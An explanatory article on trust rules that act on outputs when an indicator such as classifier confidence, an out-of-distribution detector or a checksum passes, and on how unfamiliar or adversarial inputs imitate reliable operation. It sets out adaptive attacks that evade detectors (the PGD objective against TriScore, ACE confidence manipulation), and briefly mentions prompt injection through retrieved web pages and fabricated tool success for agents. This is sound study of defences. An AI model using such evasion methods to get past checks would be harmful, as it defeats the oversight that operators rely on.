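# Trust rules that rely on signs of reliable operation, and how inputs can imitate those signs

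## What is a trust rule, and what does an indicator tell it?

Automated systems often produce results faster than people can check them, so many are designed to act on a result only when some observable sign suggests that conditions are normal. For example, a program that sorts wildlife camera pictures might use an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. The classifier names the animal and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence exceeds 0.95, the program files the picture under that name. Otherwise, it sends the picture to a person.

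This arrangement is a trust rule, which accepts an output, a measurement or a message when an indicator passes, and otherwise uses a fallback. An indicator is an observable quantity that serves as evidence that a system is working in conditions where it is reliable. Here the indicator is the confidence, the threshold is 0.95, the action is filing the picture, and the fallback is the person. The operator wants to know whether the reliable condition holds, meaning that the picture is of a kind the classifier handles well: an animal from its list, in decent light, with enough of its body in the frame. The program has no way to observe this condition, which is why the rule uses the confidence score.

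Machine-learning researchers study rules like this as selective classification, or classification with a reject option. In *Learn then Test* (2021), the rule returns the class with the highest score if that score exceeds a number λ, and the empty set otherwise. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to 1970 work in which Chow weighed errors against an explicit penalty for rejecting a case.

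The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong filing is compared with a check by a person. Suppose a wrong filing counts as a loss of 1 and a check counts as a loss of *c*. If *p* is the true probability that the answer is right, filing has an average loss of 1 − *p*, so it is the better choice whenever *p* exceeds 1 − *c*. A threshold of 0.95 therefore suits an operator for whom one wrong filing is as bad as twenty checks. This reasoning holds only if *p* is a real probability, and a confidence score may not be one.

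Indicators need not come from the classifier's own output. The system in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) judges scientific claims against evidence. It breaks a claim into conditions and, for each one, subtracts the score for contradicting evidence from the score for supporting evidence. Its confidence is the largest difference, in either direction, among the critical conditions. One critical condition with clear evidence is therefore enough for a pass, even if the evidence on the others is unclear.

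Trust rules also differ in their fallbacks. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) mentions discarding the case or handing it to a more complex model or a human analyst. *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (Virani, Iyer and Yang, 2020) splits the reject option in two. Its method finds the training examples within a set distance of an input. If all of them carry the predicted class, the outcome is "I know". If they carry several classes, including the predicted one, the outcome is "I may know", and more information about the case could help. If there are no neighbours, or none that support the prediction, the outcome is "I don't know". The distance acts as the threshold, and it is useless if it is so small that no input has neighbours or so large that every input has neighbours from every class.

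### Four outcomes

The reliable condition holds or it does not, and the indicator passes or it does not. A *correct accept* is a reliable case that passes, and a *correct reject* an unreliable case that fails. A *false accept* is an unreliable case that passes. A *false alarm* is a reliable case that the indicator rejects. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the camera takes 1,000 pictures, that 900 of them meet the reliable condition, and that the counts at four thresholds come out like this:

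| Threshold | Correct accepts | False accepts | False alarms | Correct rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 890 | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.80 | 850 | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| 0.95 | 780 | 15 | 120 | 85 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 6 | 300 | 94 |

Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 prevents nine false accepts and adds 180 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong filing is than a look. If one wrong filing counts as twenty looks, and every false accept and nothing else leads to a wrong filing, the total is equivalent to 815 looks at 0.80, 505 at 0.95 and 514 at 0.99. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better indicator, because no change in the threshold can do it.

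*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the usual measures for such a rule: coverage, which is the share of cases the rule accepts (79.5% at a threshold of 0.95 in the table), and accuracy on the accepted cases. Raising coverage can reduce accuracy. In one example in *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017), a threshold that covered about 90% of the data left no errors among the accepted cases, but accuracy fell sharply at a threshold that covered more than 99%. Accuracy on the accepted cases also depends on how common unreliable cases were before the rule was applied.

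Nobody can observe the reliable condition directly, so researchers usually count right and wrong answers on labelled data. A lucky guess on a blurred picture therefore counts as a success. Virani and colleagues define reliability as the degree to which one can rely on a result to be accurate, and they object to trusting a single prediction on the basis of the model's average accuracy.

### Confidence, calibration and unfamiliar inputs

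The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, of any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the scores *z* into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and scores of 6, 2 and 1, the first class gets a probability of 0.976, and the picture passes the 0.95 rule. Most work calls the largest of these probabilities the classifier's confidence. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) credits Geifman and El-Yaniv, in 2017, with proposing it as the score for selective prediction in deep networks, along with a procedure that rejects enough cases to hold the error rate at a chosen level with high probability. The probabilities of the listed classes sum to 1, so no probability is left for "none of these".

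A confidence score is useful as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the answers are right. Among answers with a confidence of 0.95, about 95% should be correct. In *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Jha, Raj and colleagues noted that the raw scores were poorly calibrated and that calibration had worsened over the decade in which accuracy improved. Temperature scaling, a standard fix, divides all the scores by a single number that engineers fit on held-out labelled data. Dividing 6, 2 and 1 by two lowers the top confidence from 0.976 to 0.82, so the rule now sends the same picture to a person.

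Calibration is an average over a population, and so is every figure that engineers use to set a threshold. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) describes the common practice of splitting off part of the training data at random and picking the threshold that gives the desired accuracy or coverage on that part. *Learn then Test* adds a statistical guarantee. In its demonstration on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, the target is at most 15% errors among accepted answers, with a 10% chance allowed of missing that target because of an unlucky calibration sample. The guarantee covers only new pictures from the population that supplied the calibration sample.

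Inputs from the same population as the training data are *in-distribution*. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from a different source or population, such as a night picture given to a classifier trained on daylight pictures, or a picture of a species that isn't one of its classes. An *OOD detector* is a function that scores how unfamiliar an input looks and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Engineers often run one alongside the classifier to help decide whether to trust the classifier's confidence. The detector is also an indicator, and it can produce false accepts and false alarms.

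Researchers commonly compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For an OOD detector, the positive cases are the unfamiliar inputs. For the camera, they are the reliable pictures, and AUROC is the area under a plot of the share of reliable pictures accepted against the share of unreliable ones accepted at every threshold. Joining the four rows of the table with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.91, yet 15 of the 100 unreliable pictures pass at a threshold of 0.95. AUROC summarizes all thresholds, although a deployed rule uses only one. It also covers only the unreliable cases that the testers thought to include.

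### Random faults and chosen inputs

A false-accept rate means little without a description of how the bad cases arise. In a *fault model*, errors are random and independent of the check. In an *adversary model*, someone who knows the check chooses the input, and the model specifies what that person can see and change.

To use a checksum, a sender computes a short check value from a message and appends it. The receiver repeats the computation and accepts the message if the values match. *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms* (Koopman, Driscoll and Hall, 2015), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explicitly assumes that bits flip at random and independently. It gives the probability that essentially random data matches a check value of *k* bits as 1/2^*k*, or about one in 4.3 billion for 32 bits. A well-chosen code also catches every error with fewer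 than a certain number of flipped bits.

Someone who alters the message on purpose can pass this check every time. The formula is public and involves no secret, so the attacker can compute a new check value for the altered message and append it. Testing with random noise would confirm the one-in-4.3-billion figure but would never reveal this weakness. RFC Editor's *The AES-CMAC Algorithm*, an internet standards document, notes that verifying a checksum detects only accidental modifications. As a remedy, it specifies a message authentication code, which mixes a secret key into the check value. NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* entry defines such a code as one that detects both accidental and intentional modifications.

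The same reasoning applies to a confidence score. Under a fault model, the false-accept rate is the share of unreliable inputs that pass, weighted by how often each occurs. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, so the risk depends on whether any unreliable input passes and how much work it takes to find. A single passing input among billions barely changes the false-accept rate but may be all the attacker needs. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the indicator or defence it must pass. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) recounts an uncertainty check that caught 96% of manipulated images until an attack aimed at the check got past it 98% of the time, though with notably large changes to the images.

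A fault model can also be wrong when there is no attacker. Koopman and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where a hardware fault midway through a network produces patterned errors. They say one common mistake is to treat a checksum as "body armor" for a safety argument without an accurate fault model. You also can't tell from the physical event which model applies. A stray particle may have flipped a bit in memory, but *Type-Directed Compilation for Fault-Tolerant Non-Interference* (2014) points out that the environment might be "an active adversary with a laser and a stopwatch", which would be hard to model statistically.

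*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) contrasts Murphy's computer, where things go wrong in the ordinary way, with Satan's computer, a network under a hostile opponent that gives wrong answers at the most inconvenient moment. In one example, a bank's cash machines checked a customer's PIN against an encrypted copy on the card but did not tie the PIN to the account number. A thief could therefore write someone else's account number on his own card and pass the check with his own PIN. *Schneider on Security* adds that natural events cause component failures at rates beyond anyone's control. Attack rates change with what an attacker stands to gain, so the rate in a quiet year is a poor forecast for the year in which the target becomes valuable.

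Extra copies of a component do not remove the problem. Byzantine fault tolerance is a design that withstands some components behaving arbitrarily or even maliciously, but *Schneider on Security* calls it an oversimplification to suppose that this is enough to protect against attack. A classic scheme needs four copies to tolerate one bad one. If the copies are identical, they all share the same flaws, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one can use it against all four.

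### Accidental imitation and spoofing

*Imitation* occurs when an input makes the indicator pass although the reliable condition does not hold. *Accidental imitation* is unintended and usually caused by an unfamiliar input. *Spoofing* is deliberate imitation by an attacker. Both immediately produce a false accept, and the program's log may look the same in either case. Koopman and colleagues' glossary covers both under "masquerade fault", which it defines as a message that appears to come from a trusted node, either because an untrusted node sent it or because corruption in transit changed its header.

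Attackers can also push an indicator in the opposite direction. Ledda and colleagues distinguish overconfidence attacks, which lower a model's measured uncertainty, from underconfidence attacks, which raise it. An underconfidence attack makes the indicator fail, so it doesn't imitate reliable operation, but it sends the fallback too many false alarms. An operator with a long queue may then be tempted to lower the threshold.

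In classifiers, imitation means high confidence on a picture that the network cannot judge, either because it shows an animal missing from the network's list or because an attacker has adjusted the pixels. In sensors, it means readings that agree but are all wrong, as when several satellite signals carry matching errors or a ground transmitter sends a navigation receiver a consistent set of counterfeit signals. In language models, it means text that appears to have authority it lacks, such as a passage in a retrieved web page that is laid out like an instruction from the operator, whether by chance or on purpose.

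For language-model agents, programs in which a model calls software tools to carry out a task, a tool's report of success is another sign of reliable operation. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) lists tools that do nothing among its non-malicious faults and fabricated tool success among its adversarial behaviours. An agent that goes ahead whenever a tool reports success could accept both. The paper's threat model excludes attackers who can compromise the organisation's identity roots or alter protected clocks, and leaves those attacks to lower-level protection.

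## Why do unfamiliar inputs sometimes look normal by accident?

In classifiers, an unfamiliar picture sometimes looks normal because of how the network turns an input into a confidence score. In other cases, the picture lies within the range of the training pictures, or differs from them in a way the engineers did not consider when they tuned the indicator.

### Confidence that grows with distance

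A large family of neural network classifiers eventually become more confident as their inputs become stranger. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that these networks become almost certain of some class once the input is far enough from the training data, in almost any direction.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so each class score is a linear function of the pixel values. The switching points divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own linear function.

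Multiplying all the values of any input by a growing number moves it outward along a straight ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never re-enter it. Because there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, every class score changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the fastest-growing score and the others grows without bound. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so the top confidence approaches 1.

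The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very weak. "Almost any" excludes only directions in which two classes tie exactly for the fastest growth.

Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their scores is 0.5 times the distance *d*. The confidence is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.5d}}$$

At a distance of 1 the confidence is 0.62, and at a distance of 10 it is 0.993. A rule with a threshold of 0.95 accepts everything beyond a distance of about 5.9. The formula doesn't account for how many training examples lie nearby. Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem. Dividing the scores by two halves the gap between them, so inputs pass beyond a distance of about 11.8 instead.

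Each pixel has a minimum and a maximum value, so real pictures can't move outward forever, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images. In their tests, though, they could always make a network 99.9% confident about an image of random noise by multiplying its pixel values by a large enough number. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. When they brought the pixel values back into the valid range, more than 98% of the noise images still received over 95% confidence on each of the four training sets they tried, so a rule that trusts predictions above 0.95 confidence would have accepted nearly all of them.

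The CIFAR-10 network's confidence averaged 0.95 on test images from its own collection and 0.80 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. The theorem does not explain this result, because house numbers are valid images and do not lie far out along a ray.

Radial basis function networks behave differently. Each class score is a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples, and every function fades to zero with distance. Far from the data, all the scores are close to zero, so softmax gives each class about the same probability. With ten classes, the top confidence falls towards 0.1. Hein and colleagues also proved this, and described a similar guarantee for neural networks as a very important open problem.

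One partial remedy is to add noise images to the training data and penalise the highest confidence that a search can find near each one. In a test on a CIFAR-10 network, this hardly changed test accuracy, and the share of house numbers that the network accepted fell from 78% to 12%. The share stayed at 71% for photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred other classes. The training had lowered the network's confidence on images that look unlike photographs of objects, but a photograph of an object outside the network's classes still looks much like the familiar data.

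### Inputs inside the familiar range

If a classifier's confidence is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, an obvious alternative is to examine the input itself. A generative model learns the distribution of the training pictures and can compute a likelihood for any new picture, which is the model's estimate of how densely pictures occur around it. The trust rule would then reject pictures with a low likelihood instead of classifying them. Researchers had proposed this by 1994, and many expected it to avoid the overconfidence of classifiers.

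In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that likelihood can fail badly as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. They measured it in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 rated pictures of house numbers as more likely than unseen CIFAR-10 pictures, with averages of 2.39 and 3.46. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing, also rated handwritten digits as more likely than unseen clothing, with averages of 1.83 and 2.96.

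Two other common types of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. But the effect ran in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher likelihood than the house numbers.

Unfamiliar inputs can look normal because they are less spread out than familiar ones. For example, if a one-feature model has learned a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its log-likelihood at a value *x* is about −0.92 − *x*²/2. Familiar data have an average *x*² of 1, so their average log-likelihood is −1.42. Unfamiliar data with the same mean and half the standard deviation stay closer to 0. Their average *x*² is 0.25, so their average log-likelihood is higher, at −1.04.

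Nalisnick and colleagues found that pictures of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less in every colour channel, so they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 data. An approximate calculation, which they call crude, predicted that one restricted type of model would give the house numbers a higher likelihood. They also tested the idea by making pictures greyer, which reduces their variation, and the likelihood went up. Pictures of a single colour had the highest likelihood.

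A uniform picture can have the highest likelihood and still be nothing like the training data. Each CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. If you draw that many numbers from a standard normal distribution, the resulting point is nearly always about 55 units from the centre, even though the density is highest at the centre. A blank picture is like a point at the centre, because the model gives it a high density but a random draw would almost never produce it. Nalisnick and colleagues did not conclude that generative models are useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and they pointed to concurrent work that got better results with other scores or by including unfamiliar pictures in training.

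A much simpler indicator has the same weakness. *PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that assesses how far to trust a network's inputs, parameters and individual predictions. Part of the system compares each pixel with the values at the same position in the training pictures. Pixels that hardly vary in training count for more, because an unusual value there is more informative.

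With MNIST as the familiar data, this input score separated clothing from digits perfectly (AUROC 1.000), because clothing often varies near the border of the picture, where digits are almost constant. With clothing as the familiar data and digits as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC fell to 0.481, slightly worse than guessing. Clothing pictures vary so much that a digit rarely has a pixel value outside their usual range. In the paper's terms, the score detects "support violations, not support subsets", meaning that it flags values absent from the training data but misses an unfamiliar group of pictures whose values all fall within those the training data contain.

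| Indicator | Digits familiar, clothing unfamiliar | Clothing familiar, digits unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Input score alone | 1.000 | 0.481 |
| Full PaTAS score | 0.975 | 0.781 |
| Classifier confidence | 0.883 | 0.805 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.978 | 0.988 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.994 | 0.973 |

The full PaTAS score also uses the classifier's confidence, which kept it well above chance in the harder direction. But on a convolutional network, a type designed for images, the full score fell to 0.201 there, meaning that the unfamiliar digit was rated more trustworthy than the familiar piece of clothing in about four out of five random pairs.

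The scores in the last two rows of the table use distances between the network's internal representations of pictures instead of individual pixel values. They worked well in both directions but did poorly on digits whose pixels Ouattara and colleagues had randomly corrupted. On these digits, the nearest-neighbour score reached only 0.588, while the simple input score reached 1.000. The network had learned to give the right answer despite the corruption, so its internal representation retained little trace of it.

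Engineers can sometimes predict when a pixel check will be useless. The share of steady, informative pixels was 40% for the digits, 18% for the clothing and zero for traffic-sign photographs, where the input score did little better than chance. Wildlife pictures would probably resemble the traffic signs, because an animal can stand anywhere in the frame and in any light, so almost every pixel takes almost every value at some point in training. A check on each pixel's range would then pass nearly any input.

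An input can also combine ordinary values in an unusual way. Suppose a medical model's training data include people who are 80 cm tall and people who weigh 90 kg, but nobody with both measurements. A patient record with both would pass separate range checks on height and weight.

Sanad, Sikal and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction*, found this kind of problem in a model that predicts how fast a processor will run from a short window of hardware measurements, such as counts of branches and cache misses. Its average error was only 0.4% on randomly chosen test data, but its error on some windows reached about 24%. The researchers compared the 1% of windows with the largest errors to the training data on all eight measurements. The distributions had different shapes but overlapped so much on every measurement that no single threshold could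 reliably separate the bad windows from the good ones.

Sanad and colleagues called these windows out-of-distribution because the model made large errors on them, not because they came from a separate source. The result therefore shows that range checks miss many serious errors, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar inputs caused all of them. It also suggests that a useful indicator has to combine the measurements.

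### Detectors and the data used to tune them

Engineers usually have to choose settings for an OOD detector, such as how many neighbours to compare an input with or how strongly to limit unusually large activations. They commonly pick the settings that best separate the training data from some collection of unfamiliar pictures. The detector then works well on that collection, but in use it may receive inputs that are unfamiliar in another way.

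Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, showed that changing the collection used to tune detectors changed which one ranked best on OpenOOD, a standard set of tests. They also compared tuning on random noise with their own method, which needs no outside pictures. It removes some classes from the training data, trains a network on the rest, and tunes the detector to recognise the removed classes as unfamiliar.

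One detector in the comparison, PLF, has seven adjustable settings. The researchers tested it on a network trained on ImageNet-1K, a version of ImageNet with a thousand classes. Tuning PLF on noise rather than on removed classes made it better at detecting unfamiliar textures but worse at detecting unfamiliar objects. On pictures of textures, its AUROC was 0.954 after tuning on noise and 0.903 after tuning on removed classes. On SSB-hard, a collection of objects that are difficult to tell from the training classes, its AUROC was 0.645 after tuning on noise and 0.738 after tuning on removed classes.

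Researchers call test pictures *near-OOD* if they look similar to the training data but show different things, and *far-OOD* if they also differ in appearance. For the wildlife camera, a jackal would be near-OOD if the list contained only foxes, and a close-up of tree bark would be far-OOD. The table gives the range of AUROC that Mondal and colleagues list for five leading detectors, each tuned with the data OpenOOD supplies and tested without an attacker.

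| Training data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75–0.91 | 0.78–0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.78–0.81 | 0.80–0.82 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.82 | 0.92–0.94 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.71–0.78 | 0.90–0.96 |

On the two ImageNet collections, every detector did much worse on near pictures, which resemble the training classes. This is probably because the detectors rely on features the network learned for telling those classes apart. A jackal has fur, legs and pointed ears, so it activates many of the same features as a fox. If the training data had no jackals, the network didn't need to learn how they differ from foxes. Tree bark lacks most of the features the classes share, so it is easier to detect as unfamiliar.

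The gap between near and far pictures almost disappears on CIFAR-100 because the far pictures are also hard to detect. With PLF tuned on removed classes, the AUROC was 0.787 for both CIFAR-10 photographs, which count as near, and handwritten digits, which count as far. People label pictures "near" or "far" by how they look. The network's internal features may not reflect that judgement, so a picture that seems obviously foreign to a person can still get a normal score.

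An average AUROC can also make a detector sound safer than it is. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, built a detector that adds random noise to a picture 25 times and examines how the score changes. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and no attacker, it had an average AUROC of 0.847 across six unfamiliar collections. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, it also accepted 46% of the unfamiliar ones, and at least 39% in every collection. Their design gives up some accuracy on unaltered pictures to resist deliberate attacks, so better results exist on CIFAR-10. Mondal and colleagues report a nearest-neighbour detector with an AUROC of 0.91 on near pictures and 0.93 on far ones.

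Stoica and colleagues expected scores to stay stable for familiar pictures when noise was added, and to vary erratically for unfamiliar ones. Stability alone was a poor indicator for pictures of textures, 84% of which passed as familiar at the same kind of threshold. The researchers suspect that the network barely responds to some very unfamiliar pictures, so a little noise doesn't change their scores. Their final detector therefore counts stability as a sign of familiarity only when the score is already high.

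No single detector in these comparisons is a safe default. On near pictures, the nearest-neighbour detector was the best of the five for CIFAR-10 and the worst for ImageNet-1K, while the reverse was true of ASH, which sets small activations to zero. Mondal and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, so the ranking could change again for other designs. There are also proofs that in some settings no detector can be guaranteed to work.

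The most useful test pictures for the wildlife camera would come from the places where it will be used and would include species the classifier does not know. When such pictures are unavailable, removing known species from the training data, as Mondal and colleagues do with classes, is a reasonable substitute. However, this tests the classifier only on animals that someone has already photographed and labelled, under the conditions of those photographs.

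## How does an attacker make a wrong output look reliable?

An attacker can keep altering a picture until it passes an indicator, whereas an unfamiliar picture passes only by chance. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has a copy of the network and the indicator, and can compute how both respond to any change. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers, and often works out the changes on a similar network.

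### Searching for a wrong answer that passes

Suppose the attacker starts with a picture *x* whose true class is *y*, and that an OOD detector gives each picture a score *S*, which is higher for pictures that look less familiar. The trust rule accepts the classifier's answer if *S* is below a threshold. The attacker wants a small change δ that makes the answer wrong and keeps *S* low:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) - \lambda\, S(x+\delta) \quad \text{with } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

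*L* is the classifier's loss, which rises as the probability of the true class falls. The limit ε keeps the change small enough that a person would see the same picture. The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about the detector. At λ = 0 the attacker ignores the detector, and the result is an ordinary *adversarial example*, a slightly altered input that the classifier gets wrong.

Engineers train a neural network by computing the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. The same calculation gives the slope with respect to every pixel. The attacker moves each pixel value a little in the direction that increases the objective, brings any value that has moved further than ε back to that limit, and repeats. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), and a few dozen steps are often enough.

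The two aims can conflict. Suppose that moving one unit in the best direction for raising the loss adds 1 to *L* but also 0.6 to *S*, and that moving one unit in the best direction for lowering the score subtracts 1 from *S* but also 0.6 from *L*. If the attacker moves one unit in the first direction and λ units in the second, *L* rises by 1 − 0.6λ and *S* falls by λ − 0.6. With λ = 0, the answer gets worse but the picture looks less familiar. With λ = 1, *L* rises by 0.4 and *S* falls by 0.4, which serves both aims. With λ = 4, *S* falls by 3.4, but *L* falls by 1.4, so the classifier becomes more likely to give the right answer.

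In this example, any weight between 0.6 and about 1.67 advances both aims. No weight would work if the two directions were exactly opposite, but that is unlikely in a typical ImageNet picture, which has about 150,000 pixel values to adjust.

An attacker usually has to change an input more to get a wrong answer with low uncertainty than to get a wrong answer alone. Ledda and colleagues found that uncertainty rises as the picture crosses from one class to another, then falls as the model favors the new class more strongly. Many attack programs stop at the first wrong answer, when uncertainty is still high, so a test that uses one can make an uncertainty check look better than it is.

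### An attack that takes account of the detector

In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) ran this combined search against their own detector. The detector uses three signals from an existing classifier: whether the class scores, taken together, are unusual; how small a change in the network's internal representation would erase the leading class's advantage; and how far the class probabilities shift when the picture is mirrored or slightly cropped. The combined score gives the most weight to whichever signal is furthest outside its normal range, in the hope that an attack preserving one signal will disturb another.

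Against ten standard attacks that were not designed to evade detection, TriScore had a higher average AUROC than 15 other detectors on all four networks tested. Its averages were still low, from 0.62 to 0.72.

To attack the detector itself, Gursoy and Mansard used 2,000 ImageNet pictures per network and 40 steps of PGD. No pixel value could change by more than 4/255, or about 1.6% of its range. They scaled the two slopes to the same length before combining them, so that λ set the relative weight of the two aims. They set the detector's threshold to reject 5% of unaltered familiar pictures, then counted the altered pictures that the network misclassified and the detector failed to reject.

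| Network | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

On Swin-T, the attack's success rose from 16.3% to 99.3% once it accounted for the detector. Success fell at high weights, presumably because many pictures kept their correct class, as in the example with λ = 4. An attacker with a copy of the system can try several weights and keep the best.

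The 16.3% makes the detector look stronger than it was. On a pooled set of pictures from the ten standard attacks, which were not aimed at the detector, TriScore flagged only 6.8% of the altered pictures on Swin-T and at most 13.2% on any network, with the same 5% false-alarm rate. The λ = 0 attack on Swin-T was probably easier to catch than most, so the jump to 99.3% overstates how much an attacker generally gains by knowing the detector.

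Combining signals did little to stop the attack, because the combined score is still a single number with a slope that the attacker can follow. One part of the score was hard to differentiate, so Gursoy and Mansard recomputed it at every step but treated it as a constant when calculating the slope, which was accurate enough for the attack to work. The same altered pictures also got past each of five other common detectors at least 99% of the time, although the attack had not targeted them. Gursoy and Mansard state that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who takes it into account, and they limit their claims to attackers who don't.

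### Raising confidence in errors the classifier already makes

An attacker may not need to cause any new errors. A classifier that is 78% accurate already gets 22% of pictures wrong, and a good indicator sends most of those to the fallback. The attacker can leave every answer unchanged and alter only the confidence.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced an attack of this kind called ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation). For each picture, ACE computes how to change the pixels to raise the classifier's confidence in its current answer. It makes that change if the answer is wrong and the opposite change if the answer is right. If the change would alter the answer, ACE halves its size and tries again, up to 15 times, and leaves the picture alone if nothing works. Accuracy therefore stays the same, and an operator who monitors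 only accuracy will see nothing unusual.

A white-box attack on EfficientNetB0, an ImageNet classifier, left its accuracy at 77.67%. When pixel changes were limited to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost all of the 20% most confident answers were wrong. The paper's introduction reports that about 20% of the most confident answers were wrong, but its measurements support the higher figure. The error rate among accepted answers, averaged over every possible level of coverage, rose from 6.9% to 55.3%. The maximum at that accuracy is about 55.8%, which would require every wrong answer to have higher confidence than every right one.

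The average change was about 0.0026, less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An attacker who had to submit a file might need a slightly larger change, because rounding would remove some of the alteration.

ACE needs such small changes because it only has to change how the pictures rank by confidence, not which class they are assigned to. Even a partial success does damage, because if one wrong answer gets higher confidence than one right answer, no threshold can accept the right one without also accepting the wrong one.

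ACE also worked without access to the target network. Galil and El-Yaniv computed the changes on ten ResNet50 networks and applied them to other classifiers. With the same limit of 0.005, the average error rate rose from 7.0% to 43.7% on a separate ResNet50, but only from 6.9% to 18.5% on EfficientNetB0. The attack probably worked better on the ResNet50 because it had the same design as the ten networks used to compute the changes.

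SelectiveNet, which learns during training to produce a separate output for accepting or rejecting its own answers, was also vulnerable. In one version, 0.67% of the accepted answers were wrong before the attack. ACE raised this to 7.72% when it targeted the accept-or-reject output, and to 8.29% when it targeted the softmax confidence, which the rule did not use. Hiding which indicator the rule uses may therefore give little protection if that indicator depends on the same internal representation as the confidence.

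The main practical obstacle to using ACE is that the attacker needs to know which of the model's answers are right. They might use another accurate model to find out. For some goals, the attacker doesn't need this information. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of someone who wants to bankrupt a lender that approves loans when its model is confident. The attacker can raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal.

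Two studies reached different conclusions about whether using several networks helps, but they measured different things. Both tested deep ensembles, which average the answers of several networks trained from different random starting points. Galil and El-Yaniv measured how well confidence still separated right from wrong answers on ImageNet. They found that ensembles resisted ACE better than a single network, and that larger ensembles resisted it better. Ledda and colleagues found that a deep ensemble of five networks was the least robust of the methods they tested. They measured how far an attack could reduce disagreement between the networks on CIFAR-10, and the largest input changes reduced it almost to zero. An ensemble under attack might therefore still rank its answers fairly well by confidence even when its disagreement score no longer gives any useful warning.

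### Making foreign inputs look familiar

When a picture shows none of the classes a classifier can choose from, every answer is wrong, so the attacker only has to raise the confidence. In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) changed the pixels of such pictures to make the class the network already ranked highest more likely. In one example, a network classified a photograph of the digit 4 as an airplane with about 50% confidence, and the attack raised that confidence to above 90%.

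They tested methods designed to be less confident far from the training data, which ordinary ReLU networks fail to do. DUQ measures how far a picture's internal representation is from a central point for each class. DUE and SNGP add a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. The table shows the share of foreign pictures that each method rejected at a confidence threshold of 0.9. The foreign pictures were house numbers for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and printed letters for networks trained on handwritten digits.

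| Method | House numbers, unaltered | House numbers, attacked | Letters, unaltered | Letters, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 100% | 72% | 98% | 78% |
| DUE | 95% | 81% | 69% | 1% |
| SNGP | 90% | 2% | 80% | 17% |

The pixel limit was 0.016 for the house numbers and 0.1 for the letters. Measuring distance inside the network helps little if small pixel changes can move the internal representation a long way. The attacker moves the representation towards a familiar class, and the method then correctly measures it as close.

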